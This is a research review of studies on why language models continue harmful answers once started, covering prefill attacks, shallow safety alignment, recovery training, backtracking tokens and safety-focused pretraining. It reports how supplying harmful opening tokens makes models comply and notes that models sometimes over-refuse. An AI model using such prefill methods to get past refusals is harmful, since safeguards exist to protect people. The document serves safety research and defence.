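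*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on guessing a writer's age. The researchers then revealed the correct answer and asked each model to explain its reasoning. A search for explanations that blamed the text or the set-up found only 4 in 603 sessions. Some models described their own reasoning as stereotyping. But the models had not found the error themselves, and the researchers did not give them another set of answers in the same conversation to test whether admitting the mistake improved the next guess.

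## Does the same explanation hold for harmful answers?

A harmful answer need not contain any errors. If a chatbot explains how to secretly read someone's messages, every step may be accurate, so checking for mistakes would not stop it. To turn back, the model has to give up the task and leave the user's question unanswered, which it doesn't have to do when it corrects a sum. Giving up the task is also the rarest grade of repair in recorded speech.

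A model might therefore be good at correcting its arithmetic and still continue a harmful answer. Since 2024, several teams have tested this directly, mostly by supplying the start of a harmful answer and checking what the model writes next.

### Why a refusal may go no deeper than its first words

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* blamed post-training that mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gathered evidence for this by comparing the released versions of two small open models, Llama 2 and Gemma, from before and after post-training.

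Given 330 harmful requests, the post-trained Llama began 96.1 per cent of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and none of its answers were harmful. The pretrained Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the requests, but to only 2.1 per cent when the team started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening reduced the pretrained Gemma's share of harmful answers from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent.

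Pretraining had apparently taught both models that people who begin by refusing go on refusing. Post-training could therefore make a model look safe just by making those opening words likely. Qi and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

P(harmful answer | request) = P(first token | request) × P(the rest | request, first token) = 0 × 1 = 0

This model never gives the harmful answer by itself. But if anything gets it past the first token, the rest is certain to follow.

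To see how close real models come to this, the team measured how far post-training had shifted the probabilities at each position in a set of harmful answers:

D = Σ P_post(t) × log [P_post(t) / P_pre(t)]

The sum covers every possible next token t, and P_post and P_pre are the probabilities that the post-trained and pretrained versions give t. D is zero where the versions agree. In both models, D was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones.

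The post-trained Llama also behaved as this would suggest. It lost most of its protection within five tokens, giving harmful answers 42.1 per cent of the time after the team supplied the first five tokens of one, and 57.0 per cent after 40 tokens.

If shallow post-training is the main cause, models trained on similar web text should differ widely in how well they turn back, depending on their post-training. If edited pretraining text is the main cause, these models should all be poor at turning back unless somebody gives them examples, and changing the pretraining text should help even if post-training stays the same.

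### How often models turned back in 2024

Xu, Cai and colleagues (2024) measured in *Course-Correction* how often ten open models turned away from a harmful reply partway through. They gave each model 500 harmful requests, each followed by the first 10, 20 and so on up to 80 tokens of a harmful reply, as though the model had written them. The model continued each beginning 20 times, for at most 32 tokens, and GPT-4o judged whether each continuation corrected course.

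| Model | Parameters | Continuations that turned back |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct | 8 billion | 96.3% |
| Phi-3 Small | 7 billion | 89.2% |
| Qwen2 | 7 billion | 85.5% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 7 billion | 61.6% |
| ChatGLM4 | 9 billion | 38.9% |
| Zephyr | 7 billion | 21.4% |
| Qwen2 | 72 billion | 18.2% |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 7 billion | 15.1% |
| Qwen2 | 1.5 billion | 13.0% |
| Qwen2 | 0.5 billion | 10.3% |

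Edited text alone doesn't easily explain these results. All ten models presumably learned mostly from edited text, yet some nearly always reversed themselves and others seldom did. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 reversed itself nearly five times as often as the 72-billion version, which probably learned from similar text. Differences in post-training are a likelier cause, though the comparison can't establish this because the models differed in other ways too.

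Having some safety training was not enough either. The largest Qwen2 did barely better than Vicuna, the only model with no sign of such training.

For some of the models, a longer harmful beginning made turning back less likely. Each further harmful sentence should have this effect if a model infers what kind of author it is continuing. But as the beginning grew, Llama 2 and Vicuna turned back less often at first and then more often. Xu and colleagues suggest that a longer passage gives a model more evidence that something is wrong, or that some models add a warning after giving the harmful content. With a limit of 32 tokens, the test would miss many late warnings.

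### Teaching models to break off

If a model rarely reverses itself because its training included no examples of this, developers can write some. Qi and colleagues made recovery examples from 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the training text went straight to the refusal. Otherwise, it began with between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer, then switched to the refusal. They trained Llama 2 to predict the refusal but not the harmful part. They also included ordinary requests in the training to keep the model useful.

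| Harmful tokens supplied | Harmful answers before training | Harmful answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The model remained about as helpful as before. In a standard comparison with an older model, its win rate fell from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent.

So a few hundred examples can overcome whatever Llama 2 had learned from its pretraining text, at least for openings like those in the examples. This doesn't decide between the explanations, because a small number of examples could also work if the selection argument is right.

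Some post-training text comes from people who write example answers. Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary post-training lacks such examples because it is "unnatural for humans to write" a refusal after a harmful beginning. If these writers delete their bad beginnings, editing may contribute to shallow post-training as well as to the prior, which would connect the two explanations. *Self-Correction Bench* gives a similar explanation for the lack of corrections in post-training data.

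The recovery examples from which Llama 2 learned to break off also differ from human repairs in form. They switch from instructions to a refusal partway through a sentence, without a "sorry" or "wait" and without the grammatical fit that Levelt's speakers usually kept.

Xu and colleagues used far more examples and taught the model which responses were better. For each of 50,000 harmful requests, they ranked six responses from best to worst. An immediate refusal came first, then four responses that began to answer but switched to refusing at later and later points, and finally the complete harmful answer. Comparing each response with every other gave 15 pairs per request, or 750,000 in all.

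The team produced the corrections by placing words such as "However, I cannot provide" after a harmful beginning and letting Llama 2 continue. Human reviewers judged 98 per cent of a sample of 200 to be successful. As with "Wait" in maths, the model could usually complete a reversal that somebody else had started.

After training on the pairs, Llama 2 turned back 83.5 per cent of the time, up from 61.6 per cent. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2, the rate rose from 85.5 to 86.9 per cent. The team also tried four known ways of getting round a model's refusals. The training reduced how often two of them worked on Llama 2, from 71 to 39 per cent and from 75 to 50 per cent. The other two worked almost as often as before.

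In one published sample, the trained Llama writes that it can help the user insult a relative, then writes in the next sentence that it cannot fulfil the request. No word marks the change, so a search for correction markers would miss it, even though it is a clear case of abandoning an action.

### A token that erases

These methods leave the harmful beginning in view, as a speaker's repair would. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, instead let models remove it, as a writer would, with a special token that means "discard everything so far". When a model produces this token, the program deletes all the earlier text and shows the user only what comes next.

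The model can still read the discarded text while it writes the replacement, which may help it avoid the same problem. Its full output keeps the false start, as a keystroke log would, but the user sees the text without it, as the reader of an edited email would.

Zhang and Chi's team trained the models in two stages. First, the models imitated examples that had an unsafe beginning, then the discard token, then a safe reply. Next, they learned from pairs of responses. In some pairs, the better response discarded an unsafe beginning and the worse one finished it. In others, the better response was simply safe, and the worse one discarded a safe beginning and replaced it with something unsafe. The team used 1,033 harmful prompts to compare these models with models trained in the same two stages without the token.

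| Model | Unsafe answers without the token | Unsafe answers with the token | How often the model used the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | 10.8% | 6.1% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 5.2% | 1.5% | 49.9% |

Imitation alone had little effect. After the first stage, which trained Llama on more than a thousand examples of when to erase, the model used the token in only 0.2 per cent of its answers, although 4.8 per cent were still unsafe.

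Qi's team got much better results by imitation with fewer examples, but tested the model on harmful beginnings supplied by someone else, whereas Llama 3 was tested on catching answers it had started itself. Wu and colleagues found a similar gap in maths, where models learned to recognise planted mistakes much better than natural ones. The same gap may explain the different safety results, though the two safety studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

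After the second stage, the models erased too readily. On harmful prompts, Llama used the token in half of its answers, though only about one in twenty would have been unsafe without it. Zhang and Chi's team acknowledge that some of these uses were false alarms. Users waited about a second longer to see the first word of an answer to a harmful prompt, and the system produced about 12 per cent less usable text in the same time. Making the token slightly less likely removed most of this slowdown and kept the model about as safe. On ordinary prompts, the models almost never used the token.

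Starting again also wastes work when the problem is small. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) notes that a model may have written pages of acceptable text before a single toxic phrase. It proposes going back to any point in the answer and replacing only the offending part. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) makes this more efficient by having the model output the type of problem and then how far to go back. Most such changes would be repairs of wording, because the model keeps answering the same question. They work better for an offensive remark in a useful answer than for an answer the model should never have begun.

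Erasing this text could also reproduce the original shortage of examples. If developers trained a later model on the cleaned answers, its training data would include the good advice but not the false starts. To teach that model to turn back, they would need to keep the discarded text and the token.

### What newer models do after a long harmful beginning

The 2024 experiments used small models that developers have since replaced. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested newer ones, including OpenAI's open model gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with harmful beginnings up to thousands of tokens long. On one set of requests, 25 tokens reduced refusals from nearly 100 per cent to below 10 per cent, even in gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4's refusals fell more slowly, but after 100 tokens it refused less than a quarter of the time.

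These results look much worse than Xu's figure of 96 per cent for Llama 3, but the two teams used different harmful answers and different measures. Xu's team had GPT-4o look for any correction, whereas Zhang and Estornell's team searched the next 50 tokens for phrases typical of a refusal. A model that changed to safe advice without using such a phrase could pass the first test and fail the second. A percentage for how often models turn back therefore means little without a description of the test.

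Recovery training helped with longer harmful beginnings, but it helped less as they grew. After 500 harmful tokens, an ordinary Gemma 2 model refused at most 1.3 per cent of the time on any of four sets of requests, while a version trained to refuse partway through an answer refused 47 to 61 per cent of the time.

Zhang and Estornell's team then found a way to restore refusals without retraining. Chat programs put hidden markers in the text to show where the assistant's turn begins. The team inserted the marker again in the middle of a harmful answer, as if a new turn were starting. With this change, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95 per cent of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens.

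This supports the explanation that post-training acts mainly on the start of a response. The model could still refuse, since a signal for a new turn was enough to make it do so. In maths, moving an error out of the model's own turn had a similar effect. Most refusals in post-training examples probably come at the beginning of a turn, so a model could learn where refusals go as well as which requests call for them.

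The team also trained a simple classifier to detect harmful answers from a model's internal activity. It was right more than 99.5 per cent of the time at the inserted marker, across several families of models, but did much worse at the last token of the answer. The difference between harmful and harmless answers at the marker became clearer as the answers grew longer, so a lack of evidence can't be why the models carried on.

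Detecting harm isn't enough to make a model refuse. Repeating the marker worked less well on a DeepSeek model with weaker safety training, although the classifier was just as accurate. The classifier learned from examples that the researchers had labelled, so its accuracy shows that the model contained information about harm, but not that the model would use it to stop.

### Does the habit of writing "wait" carry over?

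Models trained to reason often write "wait" and reconsider a step when solving maths problems. If they had learned a general habit of questioning what they had written, they should also turn back from harmful reasoning. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* by making models continue from another model's reasoning.

The test gave each model 313 harmful requests and measured how often its final answer was safe. In a repeat of the test, the first 200 words of reasoning came from the least safe model in the group. Four of the five models in the table learned to reason from text written by R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The fifth is a newer model from Alibaba.

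| Model | Safe answers with its own reasoning | Safe answers after the less safe reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 35.9% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama, 8 billion | 57.8% | 45.1% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 67.8% | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 72.2% | 35.1% |
| Qwen3 Thinking, 4 billion | 95.2% | 76.7% |

The habit evidently doesn't carry over reliably to harmful answers. The largest DeepSeek-distilled model gave safe answers only half as often after a bad start. Starting weaker models with the largest model's own reasoning made them safer, raising the 7-billion-parameter version's score from 35.9 to 63.6 per cent. The models tended to continue in the direction the reasoning had begun.

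Qwen3 still gave a safe final answer about three quarters of the time, so it did much better than the models in *Any-Depth Alignment* that continued from a harmful answer. But the comparison is rough, since 200 words of poor reasoning may contain little that is harmful, and a reasoning model can change course before it answers. Peng and colleagues scored the final answers here, so the results don't show whether Qwen3 wrote "wait" or returned to safe content without marking the change.

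Weak standards may explain part of the models' failure. The DeepSeek-distilled models often gave harmful answers even when nobody interfered, so if they did check the reasoning they continued, they may have accepted it. But flawed beginnings also led to more wrong answers in maths, where the models had a clear standard to check against, so weak standards can't be the only problem.

Peng and colleagues then trained two of the models to recover from a bad start. For harmful requests, they started the reasoning with text from a less safe model. For harmless requests that looked suspicious, they started it with text from a model that refused too much. The reward depended on the final answer, so a model had to depart from the opening text in both cases, and always refusing would have failed on the harmless requests.

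Safety scores improved by an average of 12.3 per cent on openly harmful requests and 21.0 per cent on disguised ones, compared with the same training without these beginnings. Helpfulness on the harmless requests rose by 7.8 per cent. The models reconsidered their reasoning more often and remained about as good at maths. The improvement also appeared when nobody supplied a beginning, which suggests the models had learned to deal with some of their own bad starts.

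*AdvChain* (2025) describes a similar problem, in which a small deviation early in the reasoning grows until the model gives a harmful answer. It proposes training models to imitate reasoning that goes wrong and then recovers. In both studies, the models' experience with maths was not enough, and they also needed practice with harmful or overcautious reasoning.

### Changing what models read first

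All of these remedies come after pretraining, so their success can't show what the pretraining text contributed. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures of pretraining text, then gave them the same kind of safety training. Nearly all of the models then refused harmful requests. The differences appeared after a little more training on harmless maths problems, which tends to weaken refusals.

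| Pretraining text | Harmful requests the model complied with after the maths training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus unsafe pages rewritten to explain the dangers | 33.6% |
| The same, plus conversations containing refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus articles explaining why the requests are harmful | 20.0% |

Removing unsafe text from the training data made the models slightly worse. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model trained without harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it.

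The team got the rate down to 8.4 per cent by also inserting a warning tag into harmful passages during pretraining. When the model wrote an answer, the program considered several continuations at each step and dropped those most likely to be followed by the tag. The tag served as a rudimentary monitor, and the program did the stopping. Adding the tag only during later training gave a rate of about 30 per cent, so it mattered that the models learned it early.

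The experiment is good evidence that pretraining text can have lasting effects on safety. But in the added conversations, one person makes a harmful request and the other refuses from the start, rather than beginning to help and then stopping. The models learned more about refusing, and the study did not test whether they also became better at stopping partway through an answer.

In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) came closer to the comparison needed to test the safety claim. They kept unsafe beginnings from web pages and had a model rewrite the next 128 tokens to be safe. They then trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on the rewritten continuations, and another on the originals. The model trained on the rewrites scored 96.7 on a set of safety tests, and the other scored 85.2.

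Both models had learned from unsafe beginnings, and they differed mainly in what followed those beginnings in the training data. This supports an important claim in the argument about edited text, that a model's behaviour after a bad beginning depends on what usually follows such beginnings in its training data. By contrast, when Tan and colleagues further trained an existing model on more heavily filtered data in a related experiment, its safety score hardly changed.

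The rewritten continuations were not necessarily reversals, though. On average, about 63 per cent of their tokens overlapped with the unsafe originals, so many probably made the text harmless by changing some of it. An author who had started to recommend something dangerous might switch to something safer without admitting that the first suggestion was bad. The safety tests covered toxic and hateful text as well as harmful requests, and we can't tell from the published average how often a model abandoned a task.

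Both models also wrote poorly. When another model compared their continuations of ordinary text with those of an existing Llama model, theirs won less than 2 per cent of the time. The safety difference is large enough to take seriously, but these models may have been too weak to show how a capable model would behave halfway through a detailed harmful answer.

*Alignment Pretraining* found that adding text about well-behaved AI during pretraining can complement post-training, with only a marginal effect on general ability. But the added text described how AI behaves, rather than writers who reverse themselves partway through an answer.

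### The comparison that is still missing

None of these studies trained matched models with and without visible reversals and then tested them on harmful answers, so the effect of people's deletions is still unmeasured. Such an experiment could use small models and an invented rule, such as a ban on giving directions to a fictional town, so that nobody would have to write anything dangerous.

The researchers would train one model on documents in which an author starts to give the directions, openly changes their mind and declines. They would train a second on the same documents after an editor had removed the false starts. They would train a third on the false starts and the refusals in separate documents, to check whether having them together matters. All three models would also be trained on some documents in which an author gives the directions in full, and the total amount of text would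 be the same for each model.

The researchers would then write the start of an answer for each model and count how often the model reversed itself. They would repeat the test after ordinary post-training, and again after adding recovery examples.

If the first model turned back more often than the others after ordinary post-training, missing reversals would be a cause of the problem. If all three carried on equally often until they were trained on recovery examples, a better explanation would be the way developers train models to refuse. If the first model turned back more often only before post-training, that would mean edited text affects the prior but later training hides or replaces the effect.
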